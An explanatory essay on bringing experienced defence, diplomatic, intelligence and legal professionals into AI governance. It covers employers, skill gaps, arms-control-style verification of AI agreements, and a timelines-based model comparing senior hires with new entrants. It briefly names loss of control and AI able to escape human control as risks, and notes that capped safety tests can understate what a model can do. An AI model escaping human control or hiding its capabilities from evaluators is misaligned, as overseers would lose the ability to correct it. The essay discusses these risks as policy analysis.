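# Recruiting experienced national security, legal and policy professionals into AI governance

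## Who is being recruited, and into what

AI governance means the laws, policies, standards and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI), and the work of designing them. It became a field with its own research groups, funders and fellowships only in the second half of the 2010s, and it drew heavily on academics, students and people early in their careers. Some of its organisations now also look for people with at least a decade of experience in defence, intelligence, diplomacy, arms control or law. Most of the programmes that do this are American, as is most of the evidence about them.

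### Governance, risk policy and timelines

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2022), the first chapter of an Oxford handbook on the subject, defines the term in two parts. Descriptively, AI governance is the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how AI is built and deployed. Normatively, it is the aspiration that these lead to good decisions, by which Dafoe means effective, safe, inclusive, legitimate and adaptive ones. AI governance includes work outside government, such as a company's internal rule about when to release a model or a technical standard written by an industry body.

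People outside the field often confuse AI governance with AI safety. In Dafoe's (2018) research agenda, *AI Governance*, AI safety deals with the technical questions of how to build AI, and AI governance deals with the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it. For example, a researcher who looks for signs of deception inside a model works on safety, while an official who decides what a company must show the government before releasing the model works on governance.

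AI risk policy is the part of AI governance that deals with severe harms. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen, describes the harms that worry Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that is a major funder of the field. One is extreme misuse, such as a group using AI to engineer a pathogen worse than any in nature. Another is loss of control, where people hand critical decisions to AI systems faster than they can manage. A third is that military and information systems could change so quickly that states escalate a crisis by accident. Former defence officials and diplomats will recognise at least the last of these. AI risk policy has no sharp boundary with the rest of AI governance, and Dafoe argues that work on different kinds of risk overlaps considerably.

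Much of this worry concerns systems more powerful than today's. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change civilisation, for example by greatly speeding up science or by being able to escape human control. People in the field usually compare this change to the industrial revolution. AI timelines are estimates of when such AI will arrive. They are best given as probabilities spread over many years, since a single date hides how unsure the forecaster is. In 2016 Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. Dafoe's 2022 chapter cites a survey of machine-learning researchers whose median forecast for broadly human-level AI was 8% within one decade, 22% within two, and better than even by 2060. By the time Berger and Oehlsen wrote, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence on the forecasting site Metaculus was June 2033. These forecasts aren't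 directly comparable because they concern different milestones, but Berger and Oehlsen say that some of their foundation's early views, which once felt radical, now look accurate or even conservative.

### The employers

*AI policy in the US government*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, sorts government jobs in AI policy by where they are found. The White House has offices that advise on science, budgets and national security. The departments do much of the administering. Commerce, for instance, houses both the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls on advanced chips. Within a department, political appointees set direction and serve at the pleasure of the president, while civil servants carry policy out and stay from one administration to the next. In Congress, members' personal staff handle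 everything that reaches the office, and committees employ specialists who do more of the drafting of bills. State governments also hire, and they move faster than the federal government.

Think tanks outside government produce research and recommendations for policymakers. RAND, the best known, is also a government contractor, so its analysts may work on a department's questions without being its employees. Other nonprofits train people or lobby. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) does research and runs fellowships. It lists RAND, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (a Washington think tank), and the AI companies Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among its alumni's employers. The companies need policy staff to deal with governments and to write the rules the companies set for themselves.

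Law schools employ scholars who study how existing law applies to AI and what new law might look like. Specialised institutes outside the universities do similar work. The Institute for Law & AI, for example, published *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the field's problems and proposed solutions.

### Where the first workforce came from

GovAI traces its origins to a research group on the global politics of AI that started at Yale in 2016 and a programme that started at Oxford in 2017. Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded GovAI in 2018 inside the university's Future of Humanity Institute, and it became an independent nonprofit in 2021. He addressed his 2018 agenda for the young field to scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who put extreme risks first. He named in particular the effective altruism community, a movement of people who try to work out how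 to do the most good with their money and careers. The acknowledgements list about forty people, mostly researchers, with some funders and company scientists. One exception was Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy.

Funding had the same effect. Open Philanthropy entered the area in 2015, when few other philanthropists were in it, and by Berger and Oehlsen's account it did not know what to ask governments for. Tighter regulation in America and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might shift development to countries with lower safety standards. The foundation therefore paid for academic research, new institutions and training, including fellowships for people early in their careers. Someone who knows how to get a rule through a federal agency is of limited use to a funder that does not yet know which rule would help, so this was a reasonable choice, and it probably helps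 explain the later shortage.

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, described the shortage in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021). He wanted people who shared longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter a great deal morally. He guessed that a few thousand people in the world did, and far fewer of them had the interests, skills and experience to work on AI governance. In practice, most of his grants went to people who did not share the view and had perhaps never heard of it. Established policy professionals also had reasons to stay away. Open Philanthropy had earlier conceded that the problems of transformative AI were speculative, lay beyond most organisations' planning horizon, and might be intractable until later.

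Muehlhauser advised sympathisers to build credibility over many years of service, so that they would hold responsible posts when the important decisions came. He expected technology and national security policymakers in the United States, China and a few other places to make many of those decisions. If the plan worked, the field would develop its own experienced officials, but only as fast as their careers advanced.

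Meanwhile, the training programmes grew. GovAI's main fellowship, which brings early-stage researchers and newcomers to Oxford for three months, took 36 fellows in 2024. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records that applications rose from 670 to 9,700 in a year, and that more of them came from mid- and late-career professionals in neighbouring fields. Alumni from that year went to employers including Britain's technology department, the European Union's AI Office and the US Department of Commerce, so some newcomers do become officials.

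It does not quickly supply people who have already run something in government. MATS Research, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. For governance roles, they said the main gap was substantive policy knowledge combined with direct government experience. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, or how work in Congress differs from work in the executive branch.

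GovAI's plans suggest the same gap. Its *Annual Report 2025* promised a larger presence in Washington. Its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* lists "policy engagement professionals" among the roles most in demand, along with operations staff and research managers. In its advert for a Head of US Policy, GovAI calls the lack of a focused lead the largest constraint on what its Washington office could become.

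### The recruits and their three moves

Experienced recruits enter AI governance after roughly ten or more years in another profession. New entrants are students or early-career people who train for the field from the start. The ten-year threshold is a convention, and employers rarely state a number.

The professions differ in what their members have done. Former officials have written rules, budgets and decision memos, and have seen many of them dropped. Military officers have planned operations or managed equipment purchases. Intelligence analysts have used partial information to judge what foreign states can do and what they intend. Diplomats have negotiated with governments that had different goals. Arms-control specialists have worked on agreements that limit weapons and on ways to check that the other side complies. Lawyers may have litigated, advised companies on compliance, or taught.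 One person can belong to several of these groups, as retired arms-control negotiators often do.

"Moving into AI governance" can mean three different things. The simplest is a job at a nonprofit or think tank. Janet Egan was a director in the Australian prime minister's department before she joined the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, where she co-wrote *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a report on managing AI risks. MATS's staff profile *Jason Green-Lowe* describes a lawyer who worked as a product safety litigator and compliance counsellor, led the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for AI safety legislation, and then went to MATS to supervise researchers. These employers can hire whom they like, and some openly seek people with a government background. In a 2026 advert for an AI policy post, the Federation of American Scientists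 (FAS) lists direct government experience and experience of briefing senior decision-makers as preferred qualifications, alongside hands-on work with AI systems and a record of publications, a combination that few people have.

A second move is into government to work on AI. For former officials this is a return, but others, such as a law professor, may be entering government for the first time. They may become political appointees, civil servants or congressional staff, or take a placement, which is a funded, time-limited job that a fellowship arranges. The conditions are stricter here. Most federal roles require citizenship, some require a security clearance that can take many months, and a history with one party, even a record of donations, can close off jobs under the other. Seniority helps more here than almost anywhere else. 80,000 Hours generally advises against starting in a low-level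 civil service job, because reaching a senior position takes so long, but thinks the civil service can be a good path for someone who is already fairly senior or has a strong record outside government.

The remaining move is into an AI company, which may, on paper, be the worst fit for someone who has only worked in government. In its advert for a *Senior Technical Advisor*, OpenAI looks for political judgement and the ability to help leaders decide under uncertainty, both of which a former official could offer. But it also wants five or more years in frontier AI policy, AI safety or a closely related field, and thirty years in embassies would not obviously count. This is a single advert for a technical post, and companies also hire for other kinds of policy work.

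Many people who make their careers in American government also spend time at think tanks and contractors, some of them when their party is out of power. A former official who joins a think tank this year may return to a government department after the next election.

The US government's own demand for these professionals rose in 2026. Horizon, which places fellows in public service, recounts the events in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, the US Treasury Secretary called in the chief executives of the largest banks. In June the White House issued an executive order on AI innovation and security and a companion national security memorandum, which together gave AI tasks to offices across the government. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to one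 frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time.

According to Horizon, some of the agencies with important new roles have at most a handful of full-time staff working on AI. Horizon wrote this while recruiting for its own fellowship, but others had already described a shortage. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in November 2025, warned that the government lacked enough AI security specialists for a crisis and could not bring in outsiders quickly. Both organisations stress technical expertise, and a federal programme called Tech Force is recruiting about 1,000 technology specialists. This evidence most clearly supports hiring engineers who can test AI models for hacking skills, while the case for hiring more diplomats, officers and lawyers rests more on what think tanks and nonprofits say they need.

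### What the evidence consists of

Little current information about hiring in AI policy is public. *Some talent needs in AI governance* (Sam Clarke, 2023) drew on conversations with a small number of people who were hiring at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies, all of whom wanted staff who could develop policy. Those conversations took place three years ago, and several generations of models have been released since. The MATS Research interviews are much more recent, but they focused on technical work and included fewer people from governance. MATS calls the result a synthesis of impressions. Such interviews also record what managers say they want, which can differ from whom they hire and who then does well.

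The rest is mostly material that organisations publish about themselves. Job adverts and programme pages describe what employers want and are written to attract applicants. Staff biographies show that a move is possible, but they cover only people who managed it. The material contains few numbers, and they are seldom the ones a recruiter would want. GovAI reports more mid- and late-career applicants without saying how many. In its alumni survey, the average respondent estimated that the fellowship had sped up their career by a year and raised their future impact by 50%, but there was no comparison group of similar people who did not attend. Neither GovAI nor MATS reports how experienced recruits perform compared with new entrants in the same job, or how many experienced people tried to enter the field and gave up.

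## What experienced professionals bring and what they have to learn

An April 2026 review of hiring needs in AI safety lists the skills that governance jobs require. One is practical knowledge of government, which MATS Research's interviewees said many technically strong candidates lack. Others are working with people who disagree, explaining technical matters to outsiders, recognizing when the political moment is right, and accepting a partial win. People mostly learn these skills in jobs that require them. The review also drew on some unpublished data that pointed to a need for "experienced political operators" and for people who combine technical understanding with policy knowledge. Many veterans of government are already political operators, but few can also interpret a model's test results.

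### What each profession can do

Former officials know how to move a document through interagency review. When the White House drafts a memorandum on AI, every department with a stake in it sees the text and can object, ask for changes or delay it. Unresolved disagreements go to more senior committees. An experienced official knows which department's lawyers to call before the draft goes out, which objection is only a bargaining position, and what wording two rival departments will both accept. A new entrant can learn the formal steps from a book, but nobody writes down this kind of knowledge. Some former officials have also done work closely related to AI governance. *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's list of its fellows, includes Yvette Bourcicot, a former senior Army official who co-wrote the Defense Department's first governance framework for AI-enabled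 weapons.

People who have worked in a legislature can judge what it will pass. They know which committee will claim a bill, which member will want the credit, and whether a clause could be attached to a bill that has to pass anyway, such as the annual US defence bill. This knowledge is much less useful in another country. Nico Marquardt, another IAPS fellow, has over a decade of experience in German politics, but little of his sense of which votes can be won would apply in Washington.

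Diplomats negotiate, but they also report on how other countries see a problem. Calvin Duff spent ten years in the British Foreign Office, including a posting in Hong Kong and two years of training in Cantonese and written Chinese. He then studied how people in Chinese online media discuss Western essays on transformative AI during a three-month GovAI fellowship, in which he would not have had time to learn the language.

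An intelligence analyst asked whether a country is secretly training a large model might have some satellite photographs of a building, a power contract and a rumour about chip purchases. Analysts are trained to separate what a source reported from how far to trust it, and to ask what the evidence would look like if the suspicion were false.

Military officers have usually taken part in many exercises, which helps with tabletop exercises, where participants play officials or companies in an unfolding crisis. If the scenario is an AI system disrupting a power grid, for example, an officer has a better idea than most people of what a headquarters does in the first hour, when many reports are wrong. Lawyers can tell whether an agency has the legal authority to carry out a proposal.

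Experienced professionals from all three fields can get meetings, because former colleagues answer their emails more readily than those from a think tank they don't know. This access declines as contacts retire or leave with their administration, and a meeting is only useful if the professional brings a good proposal.

The IAPS biographies are weak evidence about experienced professionals with no AI experience, because several of the people they describe have some. Duff built neural networks at a NASA research centre before joining the Foreign Office. Fabio Garcia, a Marine Corps pilot, has built AI agents to speed up the writing of military requirements. Ben Carroll, formerly of Britain's Ministry of Defence, already works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

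### The technical gap

A language model starts as a very large set of random numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens the behavior that scored well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this stage as teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants.

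Policy professionals need to know that models are trained in two stages, pretraining and reinforcement learning, because rules can miss one of them. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

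Compute means either the chips that do this work or the amount of calculation they perform, which engineers count in operations. Proposals to regulate large training runs often set a threshold in operations, such as 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion).

A model's finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model or retrain it to drop its safeguards. Once a developer has published the weights, no government can recall them. According to *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses by the research group Epoch AI, models with public weights trailed the best closed models in hacking ability by six to seven months in October 2026. Restricting one company's closed model may therefore delay wider access to similar hacking ability by only about that long.

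Newcomers from government are most likely to make mistakes with safety tests. A model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, those that take people longer also took AI agents more tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. A test with a fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first and can understate what the model can do.

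Outside assessors face different limits. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation nonprofit had unusually high access to the company. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence could also plausibly be interpreted in several ways. A former intelligence analyst would be comfortable with a report like this, perhaps more so than a machine-learning graduate who expects to see the data.

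All of this knowledge also goes out of date, so a briefing on what models cannot do may be wrong by the time it clears interagency review. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that from April 2024 the best score on the group's capabilities index rose almost twice as fast as in the previous two years.

### How long it takes

Most policy roles require much less technical knowledge than an engineer has. Someone drafting a bill should be able to tell pretraining from reinforcement learning, read a compute threshold, explain why stolen weights matter, and ask what a test could have missed. Someone who designs the tests or writes the technical standard the bill refers to must be able to do the technical work or work closely with someone who can. As a rough guess, an experienced professional could pick up the vocabulary in a week or two. Learning to read a safety report critically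 probably takes a few months, because it depends on having read many reports and misjudged some of them.

The only direct evidence on ramp-up time, the time between recruiting someone and that person doing useful independent work, comes from interviews with AI safety organisations in 2026, and it is more encouraging. Several participants suggested that a competent senior professional can learn enough about the field to work in it within weeks, while professional judgement and outside relationships take years and sometimes decades to develop. One organisation had hired a senior person with no AI safety experience to manage its institutional relations. That person learned enough within weeks and soon made a large difference.

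The claim was about generalist roles in operations, organisation building and research management. A head of operations can do excellent work without an opinion on pretraining loss. The evidence was seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and one written reply. The interviewers were trying to move into such jobs from outside, and said this biased them towards seeing a problem. Participants also disagreed about research managers, and one thought they would struggle without a background close to research.

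The April review suggests otherwise for at least some jobs. It argues that people who recruit and train others for the field need tacit knowledge of its organisations, strategy and people that they can't get from a reading group. Employers often turn down experienced applicants for lacking this field context, which means knowledge of the AI risk field's concepts, organisations, people and disagreements. It seems plausible that a former diplomat who will mainly talk to governments could learn enough in weeks, but several months is a safer assumption for someone who has to decide what to ask those governments to do.

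### An arms-control veteran designs an AI agreement

Suppose a think tank hires a woman who spent twenty years verifying missile treaties and asks her to design the checks for an AI agreement between the United States and China. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a suitable case, in which each country must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and allow it to be monitored.

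She would begin by asking for declarations, but she wouldn't trust them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how this works for nuclear material. States report what they have and where they keep it, inspectors measure it on site, and intelligence agencies pass on tips about unreported sites. The early system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Governments greatly strengthened it after Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite inspections.

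The AI problem divides in much the same way. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, want a verifier to confirm that a state's declared uses of AI chips are accurate, that known data centres have no unexplained use, and that nobody is hiding other chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, borrows two more measures from arms control, a ban on certain activities outside monitored sites and a promise not to interfere with the satellites and other means each side uses to watch the other.

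Her experience of inspections would also be useful. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did similar work in Utah. A data centre inspector could compare a site's power use with the computing it has declared. Baker and colleagues count this as one of six layers of checks, along with security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The checks that rely on people could start with little preparation, but a cheat could probably get round the hardware checks until engineers solve several open problems.

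Then she would try to beat her own system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade the checks. She might ask whether a country could split one training run into two that each fall below the threshold, rent chips in a third country, or pass the run off as ordinary customer traffic.

She would also know that no system catches everything, and that politicians decide how much doubt to accept. An engineer new to the subject might focus on improving the detection equipment. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and, as Daley points out, neither came from a seismologist. The treaty signed later that year did not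 ban underground tests.

Christina Krawec is a real, smaller-scale example. She worked at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, and at the Defense Department and Google (FAS, *Christina Krawec*). On an AI safety fellowship, she looked for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the IAEA uses. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) discusses three in detail. She rated a shared database of public information, modelled on one that IAEA analysts curate by hand, as highly feasible because it needs nobody's permission. She rated voluntary reporting by AI companies as medium because it depends on their goodwill, and compulsory inventories of data-centre hardware as low because no international body has the power to demand them. Krawec's consulting firm sells analysis of public information, so she may have leaned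 towards the tool she knows best, but her reason for the ranking is sound.

Other arms control habits would fail. Missile treaties rely on counting missiles, each of which is in one place at a time. Model weights can be copied any number of times, so a promise to destroy a model proves little. Inspectors can monitor the chips used to train or run a model on a large scale, but they can't count the copies. Secrets are also harder to protect than at a missile base, because an inspector who leaves a data centre with the weights has the model itself rather than just information about it.

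Measurement is another difficulty. Inspectors under a 1987 treaty measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements of this kind, which trained experts can check against objective standards. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for detecting what harm a model will do. The paper finds a closer parallel to AI in the Biological Weapons Convention, which covers a field where research is spread across private companies and most of it has peaceful uses. After decades of negotiation, the convention still has no formal verification system. The think tank might have done better to hire a biological weapons specialist instead, or at least as well.

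The speed of progress would probably cause the veteran the most trouble. The amount of plutonium in a bomb changes slowly, so a limit can stand for decades. Baker noted in 2023 that a compute threshold would ideally move as better algorithms let developers do the same dangerous thing with less compute. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. A reply pointed out that the statement covers only most of the models, so the largest may have used more. Still, a treaty that fixed its threshold at 10^26 would not have covered most of one leading company's releases that year. The veteran would need a colleague who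 follows algorithms closely, and a treaty that lets the parties change the number without renegotiating the rest.

Such veterans may also become harder to find. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads expired in February 2026. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from the Vienna disarmament centre VCDNP, warns that the stall in arms control could leave future negotiators less capable.

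### Where experience misleads

People tend to reason from the case they know. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, nuclear specialists LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. A treaty negotiator may be reluctant to accept that. Daley adds that some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted that they were equal and vulnerable. If a lead in AI could become permanent, the leader would have much less reason to accept limits.

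However, veterans are often the ones who correct the nuclear analogy. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) criticises AI thinkers for conflating two kinds of nuclear verification. IAEA inspectors check that a country's civilian programme really is civilian, while arms-control inspectors check that a rival is complying with an agreement. The paper also stresses that the main obstacles to verification have been political, which people who design tamper-proof chips can easily forget.

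Misplaced confidence is harder to spot. Someone who spends twenty years on policy may never find out whether a rule prevented anything, because the results arrive late and have many causes. A funder of AI governance work argued in the April review that experience of political advocacy teaches less than people expect about which actions reduce risk. The funder had entered the job early in their own career and so had an interest in the argument, but it is a good one. There is reason to trust a former official on how to get a rule adopted, but to be more sceptical when they are sure that the rule will work.

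Professionals may remain loyal to their former institutions, a plausible risk with little evidence for or against it. A retired intelligence officer and a former Commerce Department official may each sincerely believe that their old employer should test frontier models. Either may also avoid criticising former colleagues, partly because those colleagues are the people in government who agree to meet with them. An employer could check for this loyalty before hiring by asking the candidate to write the strongest memo they can for giving the testing to a rival agency.

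## How AI timelines change the choice between senior hires and new entrants

If experienced recruits can do useful work within months and new entrants need years, hiring experienced people makes more sense the sooner transformative AI arrives. A student who starts learning about AI governance in 2027 might be ready to advise a government department in 2032. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, she will have missed most of the decisions she trained for, while a former official hired in 2027 would have had two or three years to influence them. But the student has a whole career ahead of her and the official has perhaps fifteen years, so this argument holds only if timelines are short.

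### Counting useful years

Let r be a person's ramp-up time and R the time until they retire, both in years from today. A year counts as useful if the person is working productively and transformative AI has not yet arrived. Expected useful years are then the probability that it has not arrived by time t, added up over the person's productive career:

expected useful years = ∫ P(no transformative AI by time t) dt, from t = r to t = R

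The simplest assumption is a constant hazard h, which means that in every year transformative AI has the same chance of arriving, given that it hasn't arrived already. The probability that it has not arrived by time t is then e^(−ht), and the integral becomes:

expected useful years = (e^(−hr) − e^(−hR)) / h

A median arrival time of m years corresponds to h = ln 2 / m, or about 0.69 / m.

Suppose the experienced recruit needs one year to ramp up and retires after 15, the new entrant needs five years and retires after 40, and both produce the same amount in each useful year. These numbers are illustrative, since the evidence on ramp-up time is a handful of interviews. With a median AI timeline of 4 years, the experienced recruit can expect about 4.4 useful years and the new entrant 2.4. With a median of 12 years, the experienced recruit can expect 9.1 and the new entrant 11.3. Their expected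 useful years are equal at a median of about 8.5 years.

### What moves the break-even point

Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

| Assumption | Break-even median |
|---|---|
| Base case | 8.5 years |
| Experienced recruit produces 1.5 times as much per year | 17 years |
| Experienced recruit produces twice as much per year | 43 years |
| Experienced recruit costs 1.5 times as much per year | 5 years |
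| New entrant ramps up in 2 years | 4.9 years |
| New entrant ramps up in 8 years | almost 12 years |

The experienced recruit is the better choice when the median AI timeline is shorter than the break-even point. The most important factor is how much each hire gets done in a year. If a former official gets twice as much done as someone trained from scratch, the break-even point is 43 years, and timelines hardly affect the decision because few people in the field expect to wait that long. Nobody has measured this ratio, and it must vary between jobs. It's probably well above two for getting a memorandum through interagency review, and may be below one for working out which limit on training runs would reduce risk.

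The salary row compares what a fixed yearly payroll buys, which is three new entrants for every two experienced recruits. It leaves out the salaries freed when the experienced recruits retire after year 15. An employer could then fill each post with another experienced person, and with a third 15 years later. At a 12-year median, and with equal pay, one post filled this way provides 14.0 useful years over four decades, compared with 11.3 from one new entrant. The successive experienced recruits provide more useful years under any timeline, because each loses one year to ramp-up, while the new entrant loses the first five.

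The new entrant's long career is therefore an advantage only if experienced people will be hard to find later. Armies, foreign ministries and law firms will keep producing experienced professionals at their own expense. But no other profession produces people who have spent fifteen years thinking about AI risk, so to have such people in 2041, the field has to start training them now.

### What current forecasts imply

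In *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by the research nonprofit Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones, because informed experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and many of them have wide ranges themselves. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038. He thinks there is about a 1 in 5 chance that it comes within five years, and his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100.

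Ord's distribution has a much longer tail than a constant hazard with the same 12-year median, which would put the 90th percentile at about 40 years. Interpolating between the points he gives yields about 9.6 useful years for the experienced recruit and 15 to 17 for the new entrant, depending on how one interpolates between 2038 and the next century. The new entrant's advantage is therefore larger under Ord's distribution than under the simple formula.

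Ord also reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading figure among people who expect transformative AI soon, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord divides the probability by presidential term: 28% in the current one, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later still. A constant hazard with a four-year median gave the experienced recruit almost twice as many useful years as the new entrant. With Kokotajlo's distribution they nearly tie, at about 5.8 years against between five and six, because the 24% chance of arrival after those three terms adds so many years to the longer career.

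That forecast is already out of date. Kokotajlo belongs to the AI Futures Project, which regularly revises its forecasts. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly. Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The main reason was METR's October assessment of Anthropic, which estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate and that AI perhaps accounted for 80% of the acceleration. In August, the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as METR's figures imply.

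With a constant hazard and a one-year median, the experienced recruit can expect about 0.7 useful years and the new entrant about two weeks. Cutting the experienced recruit's ramp-up from a year to three months would raise their expected useful time to 1.2 years. If the forecast is right, fast placement, which Horizon and others now offer, matters more than how many decades of experience a recruit has.

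However, the same headline number can also support training students. Suppose there's an 80% chance that the median is one year and a 20% chance that nothing transformative happens for forty years. The chance of arrival before 2028 would then be about 42%, well within the group's range. But the expected useful years would be 3.4 for the experienced recruit and 7.0 for the new entrant, because a modest chance of a long wait contributes most of the total when every year counts the same.

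The November forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord lists forecasting when something could happen, instead of when it will, as a common mistake. The difference is especially important for recruiting because some recruits would be working to bring about a slowdown. If they succeed, they and their younger colleagues will have more time than the forecast allows.

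Other forecasters expect to wait much longer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median for superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction on other subjects, was 2047. On the experts' figures, the experienced recruit would have about 12 useful years and the new entrant about 22.

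These experts may be underestimating how fast AI will progress. In October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters had underestimated that progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. In the institute's own survey, for example, experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. Still, we can't infer how wrong someone is about 2050 from how much they underestimated 18 months of progress on benchmarks.

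Forecasts also change faster than anyone can train a student. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median year for artificial general intelligence was 2027 in January 2025 and 2028 a month later. By March 2026 it was 2030, and in November his group's forecast moved back towards 2027. A funder who planned a five-year training programme around that median would have had to redesign it three times in under two years. Elmore (2025), in *Enough about AI timelines*, thinks a plan that depends on every small update is probably too finicky to be worth pursuing. Elmore leads PauseAI US, which lobbies for a pause in frontier development, and gives that lobbying as an example of a sturdier plan. The advice seems right for recruiting too, though a change from 2030 to 2027 is not a small update for someone about to begin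 a doctorate.

### Whether early years count for more

Ord thinks that people working on transformative AI probably underrate projects that need five or more years to pay off, such as founding a research field, climbing the ladder in a government, and training promising students in AI safety or AI governance. He points out that a book needing about five years to have real impact would keep 80% of its expected value if there were a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI came first. If the option that looks best before considering timelines takes five to ten years to pay off, Ord guesses that it remains the best about half the time after considering them. AI governance is itself an example of a long-term project that paid off. It had barely begun when Allan Dafoe described it to Ord ten years ago, and it now has hundreds of practitioners.

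The book comparison makes the new entrant look slightly too good, because a career pays off over decades and is therefore exposed to the risk for much longer. On Ord's distribution, the new entrant keeps a little under half of her 35 potential useful years, while the experienced recruit keeps about two thirds of his 14. Ord's list of slow projects also includes a major career change, which is what an experienced recruit makes.

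Ord adds that if transformative AI arrives in 2035, the world will be different by then, perhaps with other leading companies, a stronger Chinese chip industry and a president nobody can predict today. He concludes that people who take long timelines seriously should be less excited about approaches tailored to present circumstances. Hiring someone mainly for their contacts in the current administration is much more tailored to those circumstances than hiring someone who knows how agencies write rules.

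Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that most people should focus on short timelines anyway, because their work would change the outcome more in that case. Coefficient Giving's *Timelines to what?* summarizes the argument in two points. If transformative AI comes soon, few people will have worked on the problem, so each one matters more. They can also target their work better, because they already know which companies, techniques and political leaders will probably be involved.

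The essay applies this to someone choosing between a policy job now and a two-year master's degree that would make them 40% more effective per year until 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the essay's assumed median, the end of 2033, the two options tie, because seven years of work produce as much as five years at 1.4 times the output. With a distribution of arrival dates instead of the median, the degree comes out slightly ahead.

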